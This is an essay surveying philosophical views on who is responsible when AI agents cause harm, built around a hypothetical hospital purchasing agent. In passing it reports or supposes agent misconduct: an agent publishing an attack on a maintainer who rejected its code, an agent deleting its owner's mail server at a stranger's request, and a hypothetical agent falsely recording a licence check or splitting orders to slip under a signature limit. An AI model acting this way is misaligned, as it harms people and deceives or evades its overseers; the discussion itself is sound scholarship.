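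This argument depends heavily on the definition of a gap. It does not apply to Danaher's retribution gap, where people want a punishment that nobody deserves, because his description does not imply that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people believe in gaps. Some people assume that every bad outcome must be someone's fault. Others look only at whoever was closest to the harm, although a person who sabotages a car is indirectly to blame for a crash miles away. A self-driving car may have no operator, but it has what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, including designers, manufacturers and regulators, any of whom may have been negligent.

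Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to comparing machines with human adults. Sparrow found it troubling that nobody would face a war crimes charge when a machine did something a human pilot would be charged for. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody is troubled when a young child escapes blame.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap when its actual control over its actions is less than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. An agent imitates moral control by acting as if it were responding to moral reasons. For example, a purchasing agent would refuse to buy medical goods from unlicensed sellers, whether or not it understood why that matters.

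They measure the shortfall by risk, so a control gap exists when an agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The acceptable level may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. The machine's enablers have a duty to close the gap. If they fail, they are to blame for the gap even if it never leads to an accident, and indirectly to blame for any harm that results. A provider that sold hospitals an agent without a licence check could therefore be at fault before the agent placed any bad orders.

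There are four ways to close a control gap. The most ambitious is to make the machine a moral agent. Another, known in the literature as meaningful human control, is to give human operators enough understanding and power to correct the machine in time. Engineers can also build barriers around the agent. For purchasing, these might block payments to unlicensed sellers or keep new stock off the wards until someone has inspected it. Finally, regulators or the hospital can restrict where the agent operates, for example by keeping it away from medical devices.

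The main attraction of this approach is that it focuses on what people can do in advance. It is less helpful when several enablers could each have closed the gap. In one version of the syringe case, the provider left licence checks to the search firms, and the search firms left them to buyers. All of them had a duty of moral control, but that duty alone does not settle who should have checked. The older concept has not vanished entirely, either. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

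### Calling software an agent

Some critics think the word "agent" helps companies escape blame. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, partly by expecting one another to answer for what they do, and not a property that a model can have more or less of. They examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included some capacity for control, but only one included any element of accountability, in the form of obligations to others. They find the same omission in much of the current talk about "increasingly agentic" AI.

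The omission is convenient for companies. If the public comes to believe that a model acts by itself, blame for its failures can shift from the company to an opaque neural network. Timaite and Castelle warn that legal personhood for AI would enable "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their agent products do. They think the law is unlikely to grant such status soon. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, while law and regulation are unprepared for them. A company has more to gain by blaming its software when there is no settled rule on who must answer.

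Timaite and Castelle establish a motive, but they don't show that companies succeed in deflecting blame or that the word "agent" is what lets them do it. Nissenbaum described the use of computers as scapegoats in 1996, long before the current agents. The word can also have the opposite effect, since in ordinary business a principal often has to answer for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is indirectly to blame for what it does. This answers the moral question well, but the injured patients would still have to prove what the company intended.

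Timaite and Castelle think that a society could grant software a limited form of agency by attaching accountability to it, much as California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars. Their argument supports the tool view only for present systems.

### Agents as useful fictions

People will probably go on talking as if agents had duties and made mistakes. *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (Fisher 2025) proposes a way to keep this talk without believing it. The sentence "the agent is responsible for the order" is false if taken literally, but "according to the fiction, the agent is responsible for the order" can be true, just as it is true in Dickens's story that Scrooge is a miser. The developers are the storytellers, who give the agent a persona, goals and limits. Unlike Scrooge, the agent has real effects, such as spending a hospital's money.

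Fisher gives the example of a patient who receives the wrong drug on the advice of an AI agent. If the psychiatrist and the patient treat the agent as an oracle, it is unclear who is responsible, because the psychiatrist did not make the decision and blaming the agent does no good. If everyone understands from the start that the agent is a fictional provider of care, the psychiatrist and the wider system of care can take responsibility for its output. People can also make it an explicit part of the fiction that the agent is not responsible, so that they look to its designer, deployer or user instead. Fisher wants laws and standards to make the fiction explicit.

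A hospital could use the idea when it investigates the syringes. Its report might record that the purchasing agent "failed in its duty" to check the licence, which would show engineers where to look, while a named manager answered to the patients. But the manager would be answerable because of a rule that the hospital could adopt without any fiction. Fisher also suggests that responsibility within the fiction can itself fill some gaps. This is harder to accept, because a fictional culprit cannot compensate anyone or deserve punishment. If people forget that the agent's guilt is fictional, they may even make the agent the scapegoat that Danaher feared.

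### When everyone was careful

The main objection to the tool view is that an agent may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, even though the delegator took every reasonable precaution. In that case, the second step of the tracing argument fails. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, so it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But responsibility doesn't require complete control. An employer doesn't have complete control over her staff, yet she can still be to blame for putting the wrong person in charge of the safe.

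*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper warns of outcomes for which no single human can reasonably claim responsibility, but several people may still share it. In this case, obvious candidates include the person who made the request and anyone who knowingly let the agent take destructive instructions from strangers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an agent with no identifiable owner. Under the tool view, whoever set it running is still responsible, even if the victims cannot find that person.

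Holders of the tool view can reply that some harms are accidents, even when someone has delegated carefully. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. If the sober driver was neither negligent nor reckless, she is not to blame, however terrible the result, and nobody thinks this leaves a gap in morality. The victims may still deserve compensation, which does not depend on blame. On Porter's account, the harm also remains attributable to the people who chose to impose the risk, which is a reason for them to bear the cost instead of the patients.

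How far this reply covers the syringes depends on the details.

| Version of the case | Was it an accident? | What follows on the tool view |
|---|---|---|
| The seller forged a licence that passed every reasonable check | Yes, for everyone but the seller | The seller is to blame; others may have to compensate the patients if the seller has disappeared |
| The provider knew that the agent skipped some licence checks and told nobody | No | The provider is to blame |
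| The agent split the purchase into orders below the signature limit | No, if the hospital should have expected this | The people who set the limit share the blame |
| The provider and the search firms each left the vetting to the other | Not for anyone who should have asked who did it | Several parties may share the blame |
| An abandoned search agent listed the seller | Not for the owner, who could have switched it off | The owner is to blame, but the patients have to claim from someone else |

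The reply is hardest to accept when the agent does something that would be plainly wrong in a person. Suppose the agent passes every test that a careful provider could think of, then falsely records that it has checked the seller's licence. A clerk who did this would be to blame for lying. On the tool view, the false record is a malfunction, and if the provider could not have foreseen it, the patients receive compensation and nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reject the comparison with the clerk because the agent lacks the moral understanding that makes a clerk blameworthy.

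But the provider would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the false record. Timaite and Castelle note that a model's explanation of what it did may have little to do with how it produced the earlier output. A provider that knows this should not rely on the agent's report that it checked a licence. Even a new kind of failure is an accident only until people learn of it, and anyone who then deploys a similar agent without a safeguard has accepted the risk.

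## The view that an AI agent can itself be responsible

On the tool view, an agent that falsely records a licence check has malfunctioned, whereas a clerk who did the same would be lying. Holders of the agent view ask what the clerk has that the agent lacks, and whether responsibility requires it. Some claim only that an agent can be a source of wrongdoing without deserving blame. Others think an agent could deserve blame if it met the right conditions, and some want the law to treat agents as parties in their own right, whether or not they deserve moral blame.

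### Causing harm without deserving blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, make the most modest claim. They define an agent as something that can change its state in response to its surroundings (interactivity), change its state without any outside stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something has these features depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of facts about it that an observer chooses to consider.

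Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, uses Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses, to show that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. Menace has 304 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace played. After a draw, the operator adds beads for those moves, and after a win adds even more. With enough games, Menace stops losing. Someone who watches one game cannot see it learn, so at that level it is not adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at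 that level it is not an agent.

A purchasing agent with a memory is in much the same position. The buyer sees the agent's orders change over the months, while the provider's engineers see an unchanged model and a growing file of notes.

Floridi defines a moral agent as any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines an observer watching two hospital carers, a human and a piece of software, through a camera. Both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures as they learn. One kills a patient and the other cures one. If the observer cannot tell which carer is human, Floridi sees no good reason to call only one of them a moral agent. He answers the objection that software has no intentions by arguing that observers have no reliable access to anyone's intentions.

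This notion of moral agency is much weaker than the usual one, under which others can properly blame a moral agent. Floridi accepts that it would be ridiculous to blame software. He calls such agents "accountable", meaning that they are sources of good or evil that people may need to correct, but not "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs, which can save a life or damage property, though we generally do not hold them morally responsible. The engineers remain responsible for how they designed the agent. Floridi compares them to the parents of a serial killer in his thirties. The parents may be bitterly blamed for how he turned out, but they will not go to prison for his crimes.

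When many harmless steps add up to a harm, the separation lets investigators say that the agent did something bad, and change it, before they have found a guilty person. It achieves little else. Floridi says that re-engineering a harmful agent doesn't punish it, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river that floods. If so, calling the agent accountable helps the hospital decide what to repair, but not who should compensate the patients.

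The choice of level also matters. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues, in reply to Floridi and Sanders, that an agent with fixed rules is not a moral agent when seen from the designer's level, and that its designer bears full responsibility. Floridi's partial answer is that if tracing behaviour back to a mechanism disqualified an agent, neuroscience might one day disqualify all of us. That is a fair point about mechanisms, but people, unlike artificial agents, have no designer who could bear responsibility for what they do.

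### The comparison with companies

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* makes a more ambitious argument by comparing AI systems with companies, states and other organised groups, which people already hold responsible although they are not human beings. A company has something like beliefs and goals, and it acts on them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as having aims of their own, and List thinks that if the best explanations need such aims, there is a provisional reason to believe the aims are real.

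List then argues that a company's acts are not simply the acts of its members. Members are responsible for what the company does only if they played a relevant role, by knowingly carrying it out, authorising it, or designing the organisation. Their combined responsibility may be less than one person would bear for doing the same thing. List takes an example from Pettit, the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster. The inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Treating the company itself as responsible might have closed that gap.

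An AI agent likewise has an operator, someone who owns or authorises it, and a designer. All of them may have been careful, and the agent may still do something we would blame a person for. AI systems are in one way more separate from people than companies are, because a company cannot act unless some of its members do, while an agent can run with little or no human input.

List holds that an entity must be fit to be held responsible, so an AI agent is not responsible merely because no human is. A hurricane, for example, can do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, but the hurricane is not guilty either. List adapts three conditions for fitness that he and Pettit had set out earlier, and calls them moral agency, knowledge and control. Moral agency here means the capacity to judge choices as right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgments. Reasonable access to the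 relevant information is enough to meet the knowledge condition.

The conditions do not include consciousness. A well-run company can meet them through its procedures, such as review by a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can then challenge the company's conduct with moral reasons and get reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

### What the agents of 2026 can meet

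Knowledge is the easiest of these conditions for current agents to meet. A purchasing agent can search a register of licensed sellers, read the entry and compare it with the name on the invoice. If the provider gave it access to the register, it had reasonable access to the information it needed; otherwise, it has the same excuse as a clerk without access.

Current agents also have control in an everyday sense. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 essay by the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, describes an incident involving Matplotlib, a widely used software library. A volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent researched him and published an attack on its blog that presented a routine technical review as prejudice. The person behind the agent later told Shambaugh that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.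 If so, the agent met an obstacle and found a new way to pursue its goal that no person had chosen.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) denies that current AI systems have even basic agency. The paper argues that a bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas AI systems pursue objectives others set for them and do not learn from experience as they operate. The point about learning fits a simple chatbot better than a current agent, which reacts to the result of every step and may carry notes from one task to the next.

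AI agents don't choose their own objectives, but that may not matter much. A clerk doesn't choose the goal of restocking syringes either, and she is still to blame if she lies about a licence. Formosa and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They argue that full autonomy requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and being able to examine and revise one's own values. They liken AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes a system's "values" and the system cannot question them. We might well blame the clerk less if someone had raised her from birth to cut corners and she had never been able to think otherwise.

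Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a similar argument against comparing machines with companies. A person who has been secretly manipulated into wanting something is not to blame for acting on that want. Courtenage argues that designers put a machine in this position when they determine the beliefs and desires it will act on. People design companies too, but a company's decisions draw on the free choices of its human members, so a company can be responsible where a machine cannot. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

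It is hard to say whether a current agent has a weak design in this sense. Nobody wrote a rule for each purchase, and developers often cannot predict what their models will do. But developers deliberately train models to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of behaviour over others. Courtenage does not specify how weak the design must be.

The argument may also make it harder to hold companies responsible. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing with AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and doubts that we can simply hold such a group responsible as we would a group of people. If companies are responsible only because of their human members, a company that replaces most of them with AI agents might stop being a responsible party. List would disagree, because he thinks what matters is whether the organisation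 as a whole responds to moral reasons, whatever mechanism makes it do so.

Moral agency is the most doubtful of List's three conditions. Current agents can produce moral arguments fluently, and List describes two ways developers can make them act on moral considerations. Developers can build in fixed constraints, such as a ban on unlicensed sellers, which are easier to verify but can never cover every situation. Or they can train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may capture more of human moral judgment but makes the system's reliability harder to check in advance.

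Philosophers disagree about how much more an agent needs to be morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Current agents come closer to this than any computer did in 1997, at least outwardly, since they can review a plan, find a fault in it and revise it. The philosopher John Sullins adds that the machine should fill a role with duties and appear to understand them, as a robot nurse might.

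In the Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) sets a higher standard. Semler concludes that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, but that existing large language models and reinforcement learning systems (programs that learn by trial and reward) are not. Semler argues that these systems lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and that they do not respond properly to moral reasons and have no moral understanding.

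The Matplotlib incident fits this diagnosis but does not prove it, since people also do what the agent did, which was to make a moral charge, accusing a volunteer of prejudice, to try to get its code accepted. A better test would be whether an agent gives up a step when someone offers a good moral reason against it, even though its training did not cover the situation and doing so means failing at its goal. The ability to change after accepting a criticism also matters. A company can rewrite its own policies. An agent can add a note to its memory, but a lasting change to the model usually has to come from the developer.

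Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do wrong, and a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for what it does. A giraffe that destroys a house has done nothing wrong, but a deontic moral agent that did the same might have acted wrongly without being to blame. If the AI agent in the syringe case were deontic but not responsible, it would have wronged the patients by falsifying the record, and if every human involved had been careful, no one would be responsible for that wrong. This problem would not arise if the agent were a mere tool, because a tool cannot wrong anyone.

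Semler argues that handing moral decisions to current AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate and reliable, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. On this argument, a hospital could let an agent reorder syringes but should not let it decide which ward goes without them during a shortage.

### Punishment without suffering

Many philosophers think that a machine without feelings cannot be responsible, however well it reasons. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Sparrow similarly argues that only something that can suffer can be punished. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls machines that act morally but feel nothing "moral zombies".

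Proponents of the agent view can reply that a company feels nothing, yet courts fine it and regulators can withdraw its permission to operate. List thinks consciousness matters for a different question, namely whether an entity has interests that count for their own sake. Semler agrees that moral agency does not require consciousness, but adds that an agent without it could not fill every role in the moral community.

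The reply is weaker than it looks. A fine changes a company's behaviour largely because the people who own and manage it do not want to lose money. An AI agent has no such people inside it, so a fine paid from its account would put pressure on whoever had to refill the account, either the deployer or the provider. The fine could change the agent's own conduct only if someone had designed the agent to protect its funds, and such an agent might learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

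Schiavi objects that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or apologise. He overstates the point about repair, since an agent could cancel the remaining orders, warn the wards and, if it held money, pay the patients. But these steps would not satisfy a patient who wants someone to be sorry or to be punished. Joanna Bryson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, thinks it may well be possible to build artificial moral agents but sees no coherent reason to create them.

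### Legal personhood and its price

Lawmakers can decide the legal status of AI systems without first agreeing on whether the systems can be blamed. List distinguishes moral personhood, which means mattering for one's own sake, from legal personhood, which is a set of legal powers and duties. A university, for example, can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it do useful work, and nobody has to believe it has feelings. List argues that AI systems, too, should receive legal personhood only if this serves the interests of humans and others who matter in their own right. He suspects that it would not while AI systems have only limited autonomy, but thinks this could change.

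In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, under which the robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics replied that manufacturers only wanted to escape responsibility for their machines. Schiavi makes the same objection to personhood for AI agents and calls the danger "responsibility laundering". Timaite and Castelle warn about a similar danger, which they call "agency washing". Schiavi reports that states are already writing laws to prohibit AI personhood.

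List replies that making a company a legal person does not excuse its directors. People who operated, authorised or designed an agent would likewise still answer for their own part. He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. This might require assets, financial guarantees or insurance. The injured patients could then claim against the purchasing agent's own fund without first proving which firm made the mistake.

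How well this works depends on the size of the fund and on whether the patients can claim from anyone else. An account that matched the agent's $20,000 budget would cover little of the harm to a ward of injured patients. If the law also barred them from suing the hospital, the hospital would have capped its liability at $20,000, which is what Schiavi fears. A large compulsory insurance policy, with no limit on claims against the people involved, would remove most of the danger. But then it is unclear why the agent needs to be a person, since the hospital could take out the same policy in its own name.

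Da Silva (2022) makes a related objection in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, arguing that transferring liability to a representative fills a gap only if it applies rules about group responsibility that we already have independent reasons to accept, so AI creates no special need for new rules. Da Silva also considers it too onerous to require "moral" AI, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

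Courts could also apply legal standards to an agent's conduct without making it a person. List credits the idea to a referee of his paper, who pointed out that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. A court could ask whether the agent had acted as a reasonable purchasing clerk would, without deciding whether it understood anything. If the agent had not acted that way, the deployer would be liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. This handles the false licence record better than the tool view does, because the patients would have to show only that the agent's conduct fell below the standard, not that the provider or the hospital should have foreseen the false entry.

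This solution depends on having a deployer to sue. If a search agent has been abandoned on a rented server, the patients cannot find its deployer. A fund in the agent's own name would be most useful in such a case, but an owner who set up the agent anonymously is unlikely to have paid into one. Such funds would help only if payment services and other agents refused to deal with any agent that could not prove it had one.

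## The view that AI agents are limited actors and responsibility is shared

The middle position is that an AI agent acts, because it picks its own steps, but only within a scope that people have set, and that people can stop it. Such an agent is a constrained agent. On this view, the people and organisations around it, and in some versions the agent too, answer for what it does under a rule they set before it started work.

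Neither claim is much use without the other. Suppose the hospital allows its purchasing agent to buy only medical supplies and spend at most $20,000, but has no agreement with the other firms about who is responsible for a bad order. The agent can buy faulty syringes within those limits, and the hospital, the agent provider and the search firms will then blame one another. *Agents of Chaos* finds a similar problem in current designs, where it is unclear whether the owner, the user who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it should be held responsible, and any decision about this is hard to enforce.

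Suppose the hospital agrees to answer for everything the agent does, but nobody limits the agent. The hospital is then responsible for purchases, contracts and messages that it cannot list in advance and that an insurer could hardly price. If the agent can order only from approved suppliers, the hospital knows what it has agreed to. The limits also help show who was at fault. If an order goes to an unapproved supplier, the block failed, and if an approved supplier turns out to be unlicensed, someone approved it without checking.

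The general idea that responsibility is shared is common among philosophers. Müller quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2018, "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and identifies responsibility as one of eight main themes. According to one of those papers, responsibility for a self-driving car is "shifted or distributed" depending on how much of the driving is automated. None of this settles how to distribute responsibility, but Floridi has worked out a rule in more detail.

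### Harm from harmless steps

Floridi's rule applies to results that nobody produces alone. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) explains them by comparison with knowledge. Suppose one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they have enough information to work it out. In the same way, actions that are each too slight to matter morally can together produce a result that does. That result may be good. For example, between 1994 and 2007, the Co-operative Bank's Oxfam credit cards raised £3 million for the charity, partly from payments of 25p for every £100 that customers spent.

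AI agents can produce bad results that nobody deliberately chose. Cheong and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a feature to a program and, in doing so, sets how long the program keeps people's data. A developer approves the change, but perhaps nobody has deliberately decided how long the data should be kept.

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics has trouble with such cases because intentions do not carry over from an action to its effects. He states this in two forms:

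- Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*. It does not follow that Alice means to cause *b*.
- Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

In the syringe case, Alice could be an engineer at the agent provider who leaves it to search services to vet sellers, and Bob a manager at a search firm who leaves it to buyers. Alice wants to keep her software simple and Bob wants to keep his listings complete, but neither intends to bring unlicensed syringes into a hospital. If people are responsible only for what they intend, neither is responsible for the order. Floridi thinks ethics came to tie responsibility to intention because it has mostly been concerned with punishing and rewarding individuals, and punishing people for what they did not intend seems no better than punishing them at random.

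He proposes starting with whoever the action affects. In his terms, ethics can study the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and he chooses the cooked. He imagines a simple machine, like a vending machine, with four possible states, of which one is bad, two are neutral and one is good. An observer who sees only the states can tell when things have got worse without knowing who pressed the buttons or why. Similarly, the patients are worse off whatever Alice and Bob intended.

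This shows that we can judge an outcome without considering intentions, but not that anyone is responsible for it. A flood can leave people worse off without anyone being responsible. Floridi's criticism also applies to fewer accounts of blame than he suggests, because many do not require intention. For example, a negligence claim against Alice might succeed if she should have known that some search services do no vetting. So his rule makes the most difference when nobody could reasonably have foreseen how the separate steps would combine.

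### Floridi's five steps

Floridi models the rule on the training of a neural network. Such a network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. During training, a program compares the output with the desired one and sends the error back through the layers, adjusting the connections as it goes. Floridi treats people, organisations and machines as the units of a network whose joint output is the harm, and he sends responsibility back through them. To belong to the network, an agent must largely regulate its own actions, interact with others and be able to learn from the results. He sets out five steps:

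1. Identify the good or bad result that the agents produced together.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the result, so that the next one is better.
5. Repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

In the syringe case, the network includes the seller, the buyer, the hospital, the agent provider, the model developer, both search firms and the purchasing agent. By default, each is responsible for the whole order, just as each of the two assassins who shot the mayor was responsible for the whole death. As a correction, the provider might add a licence check and the search firms might start screening their sellers. In society at large, Floridi expects corrections to come from laws, codes of conduct, incentives and gentler forms of pressure.

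Floridi's comparison with a neural network fails when he makes everyone fully responsible. Training adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Floridi first assigns everyone full responsibility and leaves finer distinctions for later, so his rule does not require measuring each party's contribution.

Floridi applies the legal idea of strict liability, or full responsibility without fault, to morality. In law, it often covers the keepers of animals and the makers of defective products. Floridi distinguishes his rule from collective responsibility, under which a whole group can be responsible for something that only some of its members did. Under his rule, only those who helped to cause the result are responsible, and each is responsible individually.

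The rule may be useful mainly for preventing mistakes. If all the parties know that they will all have to answer for a bad order, and know that the others know it too, they have a reason to check on themselves and each other. Floridi therefore thinks the rule should be publicly announced in advance. An agreement between the hospital and its suppliers could serve the same purpose on a small scale, at least for the firms the hospital knows about.

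### Three cyclists and four boats

A party can escape default responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Two Dutch Supreme Court cases that Floridi uses to illustrate his rule suggest that there are other ways to escape it.

Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, a Dutch court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are each entirely responsible, not just the newcomer, because any of them could easily correct the situation by dropping back.

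The other case concerns boats on the river Merwede, where up to three could moor side by side outside the harbours. In 1931, after a fourth boat had moored beside three others, all four were involved, but the court held only the fourth responsible because it would have been much harder for the other three to correct the situation.

By this test, the search firms are like the cyclists if each could have removed the unlicensed seller from its listings in a minute. The model developer is more like one of the first three boats, because it has no say in the hospital's purchasing rules. The buyer is like a cyclist if the software showed her the order and gave her an hour to cancel. If the agent paid at once, she had no chance to cancel and is like a moored boat.

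Unlike the cyclists, parties in a delegation chain may be unable to see each other. If agents from four firms each place part of one large order, any firm could easily cancel its own part, but none has a reason to because none can see the total. It would be odd to hold them all fully responsible just because cancelling was easy. A fair test must also consider whether a party could have found out that something needed correcting. Foreseeability, which Floridi hoped to do without, then returns as a ground for rebuttal, although the burden of proof is now on the party that says it could not have known.

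### Unfairness and excess caution

Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for what they did not intend. He responds that some situations are tragic, and people are sometimes responsible for things they could not have prevented. He cites the legal scholar Tony Honoré, who argued that we answer for the outcomes of our actions even when they result from bad luck. Floridi also argues that advance notice partly makes up for the unfairness, since cyclists who know that all three will pay the fine can avoid riding three abreast. But he admits in a footnote that some people can act on a warning more easily than others. A successful executive can risk challenging the boss or resigning, while a young employee may not be able to. The hospital's buyer may be in the same position as the employee if her manager has told her to use the agent.

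How unfair the rule is depends on what "responsible" means, and Floridi uses the word inconsistently. He writes that causing a bad result makes an agent open to blame, but also that the rule is meant to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) tests the rule on the developers of AI agents that break into computer systems. The user who runs such an agent would ordinarily bear the main responsibility, but Floridi's rule could make its developers fully responsible too. The paper concludes that developers who could not have foreseen or prevented a particular attack would still be among its causes and may have duties that come with their role, but there would be less reason to blame them.

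This is a good reason to read the rule as a duty to explain, repair and perhaps compensate. That reading would resemble Porter's view that a harm can be attributable to people who do not deserve blame for it. But Porter applies this view to people who took part in the decision to delegate, while Floridi's network includes everyone who helped cause the harm. The search firms had no part in the hospital's decision to use a purchasing agent, but they would have to answer for the harm under Floridi's rule.

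The rule could also make people too careful. Some cyclists might refuse to ride in pairs, and a reckless third rider could force a careful one to drop back. Floridi compares this to motorways, where reckless drivers stay safe because most others take extra care. He suggests three remedies. People can still blame the reckless rider individually. They can adjust responsibility to each party's ability to avoid the result, for instance by excusing two cyclists who are chained together and on their way to a locksmith. And careful people can put pressure on careless ones, as when two riders complain to the third about the fine.

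These remedies work better among neighbours than in a chain of agents. A search firm can't complain to another firm it has never heard of. It may find it safer to refuse all orders from hospitals, which would be a loss if its listings were good. To counter this kind of withdrawal, Floridi proposes incentives that encourage reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business. With insurance, the search firm could keep serving hospitals at a predictable cost, and the insurer might require screening.

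### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's rule covers artificial agents as well as people. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models do by statistics what people do by understanding, because the models work on the form of a text and not its meaning. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a lecture by Floridi, presents his more general thesis that AI systems can solve problems and have serious effects without understanding, intending or really reasoning about anything. In his view, engineers have separated successful action from intelligence, and the useful question is what kind of agents these systems are.

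Floridi developed the idea in a 2025 paper. According to Giessler's seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), the paper puts AI agents in a third category between persons and tools. Unlike tools, AI agents act autonomously, but unlike persons, they have no moral standing and cannot be held responsible.

The middle position needs only part of this. It requires that the agent choose some of its own steps and that people remain able to limit and stop it. Whether current models reason is much disputed, but an agent could reason well about prices and suppliers without understanding why syringe safety matters. Floridi also makes his thesis easier to defend by defining AI in terms of agency from the start. *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, a talk summary that compares his definition with computer scientist Stuart Russell's, recommends a definition that leaves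 the question open.

### Agents under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes limited actors more exactly by distinguishing several levels of agency. At the lowest level, a robot pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, such as finding objects of a certain shape and putting them in a bucket. At the next level, the agent also follows rules about how it may pursue the goal. The third level is supervised and deferential agency, in which someone watches the agent and can stop it or take over. The highest of these levels, responsible agency, requires an agent to be able to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct. Nyholm places self-driving cars at the supervised level.

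Nyholm argues that people worry about responsibility gaps because they imagine machines acting alone, when the machines usually work with people. A child who plays with toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and supervises her, they are acting together, even if she does most of the work. In another example, an adult and a child rob a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, and we hold the adult responsible, even though the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises.

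By the same reasoning, different people are responsible in different cases. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, collided with a truck, and Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks responsibility lies mainly with the driver if the driver supervises the car, and mainly with the company if its engineers monitor the car and keep updating it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm does not settle this, but suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too.

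It can be difficult to settle whose preferences an agent follows. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who can take a 50% chance of a table at a fashionable restaurant or a certain table at a mediocre one. Both value the fashionable dinner more than twice as much, so the gamble is worth more on average. Nate takes it, but Kate prefers to be sure of her dinner. An AI agent that books for Kate could copy her caution or follow an attitude to risk set by its developer. A purchasing agent faces a similar choice between a cheap, unknown seller and an expensive, familiar one. If it picks the unknown seller because the buyer likes to gamble, the buyer seems to bear more of the responsibility than if the provider had made it gamble for everyone.

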